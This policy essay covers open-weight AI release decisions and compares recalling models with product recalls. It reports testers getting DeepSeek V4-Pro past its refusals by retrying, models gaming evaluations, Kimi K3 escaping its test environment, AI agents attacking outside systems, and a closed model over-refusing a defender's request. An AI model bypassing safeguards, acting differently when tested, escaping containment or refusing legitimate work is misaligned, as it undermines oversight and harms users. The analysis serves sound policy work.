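Kimi K3 went through something close to such a test. Moonshot began serving the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability, and CAISI published the results on 23 July.

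In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight hacking model. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading US models reached step 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

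The assessment was preliminary, and the testers ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to keep the weights private, and Moonshot published them four days later. Governments also hadn't agreed on what result would have been bad enough to justify withholding the model. *Beyond the Binary* finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

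NTIA proposed preparing thresholds in advance. For each risk, the government would choose warning signs, decide what level should trigger action, and list possible responses. A threshold based only on a model's size would miss some dangers, since newer small models can beat older large ones. NTIA cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. Size and computing power are therefore better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to withhold.

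The Drupal founder proposes two questions to ask when deciding whether to withhold a model. Would releasing it make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do? Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce the danger, or only move access to another country or website? In July 2026 he saw no public evidence that any open-weight model would make catastrophic harm that much easier, but he expected that one eventually would.

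A government can choose a middle course between full publication and secrecy. NTIA describes one in which the public can use a model only on a host's computers. A developer could start this way and publish the weights months later if nobody had found a serious problem. Until then, it could still switch the model off. Moonshot's eleven days between launch and publication were a very short version of this, whatever the company's reasons. People would find more problems during a longer wait, but it would delay those who need to run the model on their own machines, for example to keep medical records private.

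### Weights that resist alteration or expire

Developers would have less reason to withhold weights if they could build lasting limits into them. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI reports that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times, and it complied.

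Researchers have tried sturdier methods, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or training the model to resist later attempts to restore an ability. These methods generally make tampering slower and more expensive, but do not stop someone with enough data, skill and computing power. Amodei's statement mentions promising work by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which broadly aims to confine risky knowledge to one part of a model so that the developer can leave that part out of the published version.

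Making weights expire is harder because they are only numbers. The software that runs the model would have to check the date, and a holder can switch to other software. A developer could encrypt the weights so that they ran only on approved chips, but people could then no longer run and modify the model as they liked, which is much of the reason for publishing it. For now, a regulator should not rely on built-in limits when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to publish.

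### A company that held back a served model

Late in 2026 Anthropic held back models that it could have switched off after release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's voluntary pause on the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei explained that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

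Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It separately put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Anthropic decided to wait even though it can improve a served model's classifiers after release. A developer of open weights has more reason to wait, because it cannot add a classifier to copies on other people's computers. The pause is a limited precedent, though, because Anthropic set its own standard and can decide when it has met it, whereas a regulator would have to defend its standard to companies that wanted to publish.

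### Dangers that tests miss

Pre-release tests do not find everything. Only days after Fable 5's launch, Amazon told officials that it had found a way around the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the problem of evaluation gaming, in which a model performs differently because it is being tested. AISI says its results probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Users can also fine-tune a model after its release to add abilities that a test of the original will not show.

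Supporters of early control can reply that weak tests are a reason for more caution with weights, since a developer can correct an oversight only in a model it runs on its own servers. Testers could also fine-tune the model before release, as a misuser would, and a period of hosted access before the weights are released would give the public time to find problems the testers missed.

This reply seems right but incomplete. It doesn't address a danger discovered two years after publication, when a regulator needs some other tool. It also doesn't address the thousands of capable models that developers published before any such tests existed.

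### Comparable models from other countries

If a government holds back its own developers' models, a foreign company may soon publish one just as capable. How much a delay achieves therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which AISI and Epoch AI have both measured. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, all come from Chinese companies.

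| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models have trailed closed models by only three or four months in general ability, but by more in hacking. The hacking gap appears to have narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, based on AISI's figures. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is still closing. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

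Open-weight models can also be cheaper to misuse. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

On these figures, one country's rule would delay a dangerous ability by perhaps half a year. NTIA calls the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight one matching it the "policymaking runway". Governments can use this time to write rules, and defenders to repair their software. CEPS hopes the lag will help defenders, but points out that early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already well protected. A hospital that hears about the danger when everyone else does gains very little from the delay.

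Half a year may also be too short if defenders keep their current practices. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders would need to deliver fixes sooner after writing them, which they can start doing whether or not anyone withholds a model.

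Amodei proposes slowing the competitors as well. He would stop sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation, which he says helps Chinese companies stay within months of the US frontier. He also says pre-release testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate because it too has reason to fear biological weapons. He has a commercial interest in slowing Chinese rivals, but his argument is sound regardless, because a rule that binds only some publishers cannot keep an ability private for long.

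Amodei rejects the popular proposal to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because criminals and hostile governments would ignore the ban and it would do little for safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, which nobody can switch off later.

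### The loss of outside scrutiny

Withholding weights also keeps them from independent researchers. This objection gained corporate support in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price and US officials considered restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the companies argue that open weights let universities, public institutions and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own.

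In a passage quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the letter also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of the signatories sell open-weight models or the chips and computing that run them. AISI, which sells none of these, accepts part of the point and says that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. NTIA similarly warned in 2024 that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether one was justified.

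Open models can help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who criticizes open release in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

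Amodei makes the same point about biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but developing a vaccine could take years. The balance between attackers and defenders probably varies by field, so a government could reasonably allow a model with strong coding skills to be released sooner than one that helps people make pathogens.

Outsiders can study a withheld model if its developer gives them access. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. NTIA suggested structured access for researchers, who could examine a model without its weights being released to the public. Either arrangement would preserve some scrutiny, but fewer people would take part than with a model on a public hub, which anyone can examine without asking. A developer could also turn away a researcher whose findings it feared.

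## The case for restricting distribution or use instead of recalling copies

Some people accept that nobody can recover every copy of a published model, but still want governments to act after publication. One proposal is a distribution ban, which would remove a dangerous model from the hubs, cloud services and commercial products through which most people get it. Another is use-based regulation, which would usually leave the model available and set rules for what people build and do with it.

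### Driving a model underground

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for banning the distribution of only those models that fail a mandatory safety assessment, which would apply equally to open and closed models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks banning all open-weight models would be a terrible idea.

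The argument is that an assessment cannot be enforced if a developer can still publish a model that fails it, so the government needs some way to restrict access. MacCarthy says that people who want the weights have to get them from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. US law can reach all of these companies. Copies would survive elsewhere, but using one would become an underground activity, like buying stolen credit card numbers, and ordinary firms would avoid it.

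The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun laws, which have made many countries safer even though some criminals evade them. The comparison is loose, because nobody can copy a gun for free. MacCarthy's other examples, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, are closer because they involve files, as weights do. Laws have not eliminated these files, but they give reputable companies a strong reason not to host them.

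MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach hosts and customers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China to close this gap. The United States could offer access to its market in return for compliance with its safety rules. China already sets a similar condition. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, developers must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that they meet the country's content rules before offering a model to the Chinese public.

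### Hubs, clouds, government buyers and liability

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of a distribution ban. Governments can apply one at four main points, each of which affects different people.

**Hub removal.** In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested that the government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, or to offer them only in select cases. An order to Hugging Face would affect people who would otherwise download the model with a few clicks, and programs that fetch it automatically. It would not affect people who already have a copy, people who get one from a friend, or users of hubs outside the country, such as ModelScope in China. A hub can automatically detect exact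 copies of a banned file, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so a modified version under a new name could escape notice.

**Cloud hosting bans** matter most for very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people have the hardware to run. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies a Commerce Department programme for information and communications technology that could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese developers' servers. In June 2024 the department used this authority to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it used the same authority to ban a category of technology for internet-connected vehicles from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

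Both bans depended on the supplier's nationality, so banning a dangerous model from an American or French developer would probably require a different legal basis. A hosting ban would also be easier to enforce in a cloud company's own catalogue than on its rented servers, because the company knows which models it lists but may not know what customers have loaded onto the servers. Customers can also rent servers abroad.

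Even the catalogue models may have had little scrutiny. According to the same article, Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

**Procurement bans.** A government can refuse to buy a model or anything built on it. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had. The department didn't disclose the order until October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026).

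Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" but exempts national security systems. Agencies can ask for exceptions, for example if they could not otherwise carry out a critical task. A ban like this also affects companies that sell to the government. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that under an earlier order of the same type, a contractor that found a banned product in use had three business days to report it.

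Private companies with no government contracts can ignore a procurement ban. Some may follow it anyway, because software firms and cloud providers often want to sell to everyone, including the government. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the DeepSeek order to have this effect.

The order also leaves out similar models. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that it names no other Chinese developer, although officials have raised concerns about several. One of the order's main justifications is that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, which applies when an agency uses DeepSeek's own service but not when it runs the weights on its own computers.

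**Liability.** A government could also make companies pay for harm caused by a banned model that they host or build into a product. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the proposal.

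Liability can change a company's behaviour before any inspection, because insurers and large customers will ask which models it uses. It has much less effect on people who are anonymous or have no assets, including many hobbyists who give away tools and nearly all criminal groups.

A company may also break any of these rules without knowing it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China jointly found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track. A supplier can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling the buyer. The committees compare this with the equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American phone networks, although engineers could find that equipment on the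 towers.

### Rules for whoever controls the decision

On dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, argues for use-based regulation. When a developer publishes weights, control passes to several parties, and Buytaert thinks each should answer for the decisions they control. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, and hubs for showing where files came from and whether anyone had tampered with them. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

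Most of the rules would apply to products, because a model on its own only produces outputs. Suppose a model in a coding tool writes a command that would delete a customer database. The tool can run the command only if people have given it the necessary permissions. A rule requiring a person to approve such commands would protect the database whichever model wrote them, even a renamed derivative that regulators didn't know about.

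Buytaert once wanted an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for software, but now thinks cars are a better comparison. The government sets safety standards and carmakers certify that they meet them. Drivers must pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each of these rules applies to someone who could prevent an accident, though none makes driving safe on its own.

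Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also suggests that policymakers pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights, calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and admits that modified versions of a published model are difficult to trace or reverse.

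Buytaert would let a government block a model only if rules for products and users could not prevent a serious danger in time. Even then, he would require clear evidence that the model made catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking its release would have a real benefit. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or similarly systemic harm, not ordinary fraud and abuse.

He wrote this two-part test for models whose developers have not yet published the weights. After publication, the second condition is much harder to meet because people can get the model elsewhere. A regulator applying the test to a model already in wide use would probably have to leave it on the hubs and rely on the other rules.

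### How much risk a model adds

Buytaert's first condition is a version of the added-risk test, which measures what a model enables beyond the tools people already have. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack and 10 succeed using search engines, ordinary software and older models. With a new model, 14 succeed. The new model's added risk is four successful attacks, even though all 14 successful groups used it.

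A ban cannot prevent more harm than the model adds. If a ban kept the new model from a quarter of the groups, it would prevent about one successful attack, assuming the model helped every group equally. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the same issue by asking whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily.

An alarming demonstration is not enough to meet the test. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic. Yoon asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. To know how much risk that answer adds, a regulator would need to compare it with what a determined person could learn from published research and check whether the method would work.

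One weakness of the test is that its baseline keeps changing. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer judged the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, to be about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model may have added a lot of risk when released, but an equally capable model released a month later would add very little, because attackers could already use Zhipu's. Each model in a series could therefore pass the test while the total risk rose a good deal. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every new model with the tools available on a fixed date.

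In 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models against thresholds NTIA proposed, and to consider intervening only when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Even then, NTIA thought the best response would often be a measure outside the model itself, such as controls on dangerous physical materials or better filters for fraudulent emails. It also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

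US policy has followed this advice only in part. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit exports of advanced models, exempted openly published weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has published several reports on Chinese open-weight models. But a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and that the department then held the results for months.

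Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) confirms that the White House's voluntary review leaves out open models. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) adds that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

The government has meanwhile moved towards restrictions based on a model's country of origin. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) says the administration supports open weights but accuses Moonshot of copying an American model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over such copying and was relying partly on procurement bans. NTIA's approach would have started with a model's capabilities, which matter more than its origin if the worry is hacking or biological weapons.

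### A hospital, a hobbyist and a criminal group

Suppose that a year after a developer publishes a model, tests show that it is very good at breaking into computer networks. A hospital uses a supplier's software, built on the model, to summarise patients' notes. A hobbyist runs a compressed version at home, and a criminal group uses the model to attack companies.

| User | Under a distribution ban | Under use-based regulation |
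|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Loses the model when its supplier replaces it | Keeps the model, with limits on what the software can do |
| Hobbyist | Keeps the old copy but struggles to get new versions | Notices almost no change |
| Criminal group | Keeps its copy, and may need to rent computers abroad | Faces more penalties and perhaps better-defended targets |

Both policies affect the hospital most. A distribution ban would force its supplier to switch models and retest the software, which could take months, even though the danger never came from summarising notes. Use-based rules might let the software draft a note but require a clinician's approval before it changed a prescription.

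Criminal users change their behavior least. The House committees cite public reports that in late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The American order against DeepSeek was already in force but covered only American agencies. Removing the model from every hub would have helped only if the attacker had not yet downloaded it. Better security at the banks could have stopped the attack whichever model the attacker used.

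The policies differ most for people like the hobbyist. The vast majority are harmless, but a few might misuse a model if they could download it in minutes, yet give up if they had to hunt for it. The case for a distribution ban depends heavily on how many such people there are and how much damage they could do. Neither MacCarthy nor Buytaert offers an estimate.

### Who would obey the rules

Critics of a distribution ban say it restricts the wrong people. Amodei said in Anthropic's July statement that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban could even hurt defenders. During its breach, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model only after a closed American model had misclassified its request for help as hacking and refused it.

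MacCarthy's best answer is that a model can be dangerous in ordinary use. AI agents from leading American companies have attacked outside systems without anyone intending it. Researchers found that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into outside systems. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

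Law-abiding businesses are the most exposed to faults like these, so a ban would prevent much of the harm even if only they obeyed it. Amodei's objection is therefore fairly weak against a ban meant to keep a faulty model out of products, though it is strong against one meant to stop criminals.

Use-based regulation has trouble with criminals too. Criminals who run their own copy control every decision about it and will ignore whatever responsibilities the law assigns them. Punishing them afterwards would not undo a pandemic. Buytaert proposes blocking the rare model that would make catastrophe much easier, but this works only if someone tests the model before its developer publishes it. The American review does not cover open-weight models, so the government could easily miss the dangerous model he expects.

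NTIA's measures outside the model are a better answer, at least for some dangers. Someone with a model that explains how to grow a virus still needs materials and equipment, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. That refusal protects people against every copy of the model, including those no regulator knows about. No supplier can block hacking in the same way, so each hospital and bank has to fix its own software before somebody attacks it.

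## How much of a recalled product is actually recovered or repaired

Arguments about withdrawing AI models all depend on how many copies a withdrawal order would reach. Nobody has measured this for models, but American regulators have counted the results of thousands of product recalls. Carmakers fix about six in ten recalled vehicles within roughly fifteen months of offering a repair. Some software repairs sent over the air have reached more than 99% of the affected cars. Recalls of household goods often recover very few of the items people have already bought.

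Much of this variation has known causes, so the figures give some idea of how a recall of an AI model would go. A served model meets most of the conditions for a successful recall, while an open-weight model meets very few. Open-weight models can also be copied, a difficulty that doesn't arise in car recalls.

### How regulators calculate the rate

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) divides the number of units that firms repaired, replaced or refunded by the number they recalled. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, uses a more forgiving formula, set out in NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025):

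completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Remedied vehicles include those that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair. Suppose a carmaker recalls 1,000 cars, of which 100 have been scrapped, and repairs 540. NHTSA's formula excludes the scrapped cars and gives 60%, while dividing by all 1,000 gives 54%. The two regulators' figures are therefore not directly comparable.

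Averages across recalls can also mislead. In 2020 Fiat Chrysler repaired every car in a recall of about 700 and 86% of the cars in a recall of about 3,000. The simple average of the two rates is 93%, but the company repaired only 89% of the cars overall. NHTSA reports the weighted average, in which larger recalls count for more.

Both formulas miss people who deal with the hazard themselves. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a fast-food meal toy. A parent who hears about the recall and throws the toy away has removed the danger, but CPSC's figures still count the toy as uncorrected. *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), by CPSC staff, concludes that the rate probably underestimates how well recall notices work. Recall figures for a dangerous AI model would likewise miss anyone who deleted it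 without telling anyone.

Other errors could make the rate look too high. Companies supply the numbers, and NHTSA says it cannot verify how many cars they repaired or wrote off as scrapped or stolen. CPSC relies on monthly progress reports from companies, but many are missing. GAO reviewed recalls below the highest hazard class that closed between 2016 and 2020, and found that a quarter of companies had filed fewer than half of the reports they owed. In one case CPSC heard nothing for ten months.

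GAO also criticised CPSC for judging recalls by the correction rate alone. It suggested adding other measures, such as how many buyers a firm had contacted directly. These would help show whether owners never heard about a recall or heard about it and ignored it, since the two problems need different solutions.

### Warehouses and homes

CPSC's best-known figure comes from its 2017 workshop. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. But this figure includes units still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are much easier to retrieve than units in people's homes.

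Correction rates were far lower for units that consumers held. According to the data CPSC presented at the workshop, firms corrected 6% of these units when they announced the recall by press release and 50% when they could contact nearly all buyers directly.

A recall can have a high overall correction rate even when few of the products in homes are recovered. In a made-up example, a company recalls 1,000 heaters, 630 of them in warehouses and shops and 370 in homes. It retrieves all 630 unsold heaters but only 22 (6%) of those in homes. The overall correction rate is 65%, but 348 families still have a dangerous heater.

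A regulator could easily make the same mistake with an AI model. If it ordered ten websites to delete a model and nine complied, it could report 90% compliance even if no user had deleted a copy. A completion rate for an open-weight model would have to count the copies that users hold, and nobody knows how many there are.

The difference between 6% and 50% suggests that direct contact matters a great deal, and Williams calls direct-notice recalls the most effective kind. But the comparison probably overstates the effect, because firms that know their buyers are more likely to sell expensive goods or to sell online, and people have more reason to return an expensive product anyway.

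The share of a recalled product that is recovered depends heavily on its price. A British study from 2000, which CPSC staff cite, found that recalls of items costing less than £10 usually recovered under 10% of them, while recalls of more expensive items recovered 44% to 51%. Someone who returns an expensive product gets a refund, a replacement or a repair, whereas someone who deletes a free model gets nothing and may lose months of work built on it.

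More recently, *Recall Reality* (2024) found that companies had corrected, on average, 22% of the recalled children's products that consumers held. Kids In Danger, the American product-safety charity that published the report, asked CPSC for progress reports on 96 children's products recalled in 2022 and based its analysis on the 34 it received with at least nine months of usable data. The report gives the average for all units, including unsold stock, as 46% in one place and 43% in another.

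This is higher than CPSC's 6%, but the sample leans toward small recalls. Companies had used a federal law to keep the results of another 23 recalls secret, and those were on average 4.7 times as large as the recalls with usable data. Kids In Danger got no results for a recall of 2.2 million baby rockers, but got 17 months of reports on a recall of 84 baby mirrors. The charity presumes that the secret recalls went badly. That may be true, but companies could also have other reasons for secrecy, such as lawsuits.

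### Why owners do not respond

An owner has to notice a recall, understand it, decide that the danger justifies the effort, and then act. Some owners drop out at every step. CPSC staff studied 32 recalls of cribs and pushchairs, which covered more than 13 million units with an average price of $188. Only about a quarter of the people believed to still be using the products contacted the company about the recall.

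Most of these people were presumably parents whose own children were in danger. A person with a copy of a dangerous AI model usually has a weaker reason to act, because the likely victims are strangers. A recall of a model would have to rely on the holders' conscience or fear of the law, and some of the holders whose compliance matters most would have neither.

Making it easier to contact owners helps modestly. After a US rule began requiring a postage-paid registration card with each new child car seat, the share of seats that owners registered rose from 3% to an average of 27%, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. If the cards caused the whole improvement, roughly one extra seat was repaired for every three extra registrations, but other changes over those years may have contributed.

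Registrations also go out of date when people move house or sell products second-hand. In the year before CPSC's report, 18% of American children aged one to four moved house. A model hub that collects an email address before each download would have a similar problem, since people change jobs and abandon accounts.

### Cars, where the owner is usually known

Car recalls have a large advantage because cars are registered with the state and carry a unique number. Manufacturers must write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect to NHTSA and must offer a free remedy. If the repair isn't ready by then, they must write again when it is.

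The agency studied 3,297 recalls of light vehicles from 2010 to 2022, covering about 336 million vehicles. Because older recalls have had more time for repairs, it compared them all at the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available. The major manufacturers had remedied 61% of their recalled vehicles by then. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022.

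Manufacturers had still not fixed about four in ten recalled cars after more than a year, even with a register of owners, a letter to each one and a free repair.

Age makes a big difference. For recalls issued from 2018 to 2022, the rates were:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Share remedied by the fifth quarter |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 84% |
| 4 to 9 years | 63% |
| 10 years or more | 34% |

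These figures are approximate because manufacturers do not report how many cars of each age they repaired. A recall of mostly new cars goes in the bottom row if it includes one old model year. According to NHTSA, the likely reason for the pattern is that new cars often return to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, while older ones change hands and go to independent garages.

The huge recalls of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata show how low repair rates can be for old products. Some of the cars were 20 years old. Mercedes-Benz had remedied 12% of its vehicles in the Takata recalls by the fifth quarter, compared with 70% in its other recalls. Age was not the only cause, because replacement parts were also scarce. Rates for the Takata recalls have improved a good deal since 2018, after NHTSA organised the supply of parts and manufacturers did more to find owners and offer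 incentives.

Delay has a similar effect. Manufacturers that offered a remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect fixed about 67% of their recalled vehicles, while those that took a year fixed about 45%. An owner who receives a warning but can't get a repair may ignore the next letter. Defects that take a year to solve may also tend to affect older cars or need more troublesome repairs, so a faster remedy might not close the whole gap.

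NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors of the completion rate and found that the age of the oldest vehicle, the delay before a remedy and the manufacturer mattered most. Whether the official description of the risk mentioned death, fire or injury was not among the top three. The agency admits that these words are a crude measure of danger, since a warning about a tyre-pressure label can also mention a crash. Still, regulators should be wary of assuming that a frightening hazard will make people comply with a recall.

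Much of the variation remains unexplained. NHTSA's model predicted the repair rate to within ten percentage points for only 61% of recalls, and the agency had no data on owners' incomes, where they lived or what a repair would normally cost. In its advice to manufacturers, NHTSA mentions other influences, including whether they have the current owner's contact details and how convenient the repair is. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) also finds that repair rates depend partly on whether owners know about the recall.

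### Repairs that need nothing from the owner

An over-the-air update removes most of the steps at which owners drop out, because the manufacturer sends new software to the car and the owner does not have to visit a dealer. Three large recalls that offered software repairs show how much this can help and how much the benefit can vary.

| Recall | Vehicles | Remedied at first report | Remedied at latest report | Still unrepaired |
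|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot controls | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 98.8% after 8 quarters | About 23,700 |
| Tesla, unlatched-hood warning | 1,849,638 | 89.9% | 99.3% after 8 quarters | About 13,000 |
| Ford, power brake assist | 312,120 | 59.9% | 92.1% after 4 quarters | About 24,800 |

The Tesla figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). Both recalls had reached nearly 90% of the cars by their first quarterly reports, well above what ordinary car recalls achieve after five quarters. Both then slowed. The hood recall took about fifteen more months to go from 90% to 99%, and 13,000 cars still lacked the fix in July 2026.

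Tesla reported no scrapped, stolen or exported vehicles in either recall, which is hard to believe for about two million cars over two years. Excluding such vehicles from the calculation would raise the rates slightly.

Ford's recall was slower, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026), even though owners could get the software over the air or from a dealer (Fox Business, *Ford recalls 312K trucks and SUVs over brake failure risk*). The results of remote repair therefore vary, probably depending on how many cars are connected and whether their owners have to approve the update.

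The fastest of these repairs was for a rear-view camera that could stay blank for up to 11 seconds. Tesla's engineers learned of the fault on 10 April 2026, and the company began sending out a fix the next day, more than two weeks before it formally decided a recall was necessary. By the time it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) on 21 May, more than 99.92% of the 218,868 cars had the new software, leaving at most about 175 without it.

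NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* allows a rough comparison within one company, since it includes 12 Tesla recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025. The five largest, each covering more than 29,000 cars, had completion rates of 96.5% to 99.7%, while the seven smaller ones had rates of 69.4% to 88.7%. This gap suggests that having Tesla's customers is not enough for a recall to reach 99%. However, the list does not separate remote repairs from physical ones, so we can't use it to establish whether software made the difference.

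A high completion rate also does not show that the repair works. After Tesla had updated most of the cars in the Autopilot recall, NHTSA began investigating whether the changes kept drivers attentive (Drive Tesla, *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall*, 2024). Similarly, the developer of a served model might install a new safety filter for every user within an hour, and users might find a way around it the next day.

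### The phones that Samsung switched off

Tesla's updates improved the cars, so owners had little reason to resist them. Samsung, by contrast, used an update in 2016 to make its Galaxy Note 7 phones useless because their batteries could catch fire. The company had first replaced the phones, but some of the replacements burned too. In October it stopped production and recalled all Note 7s, including about 1.9 million in the United States.

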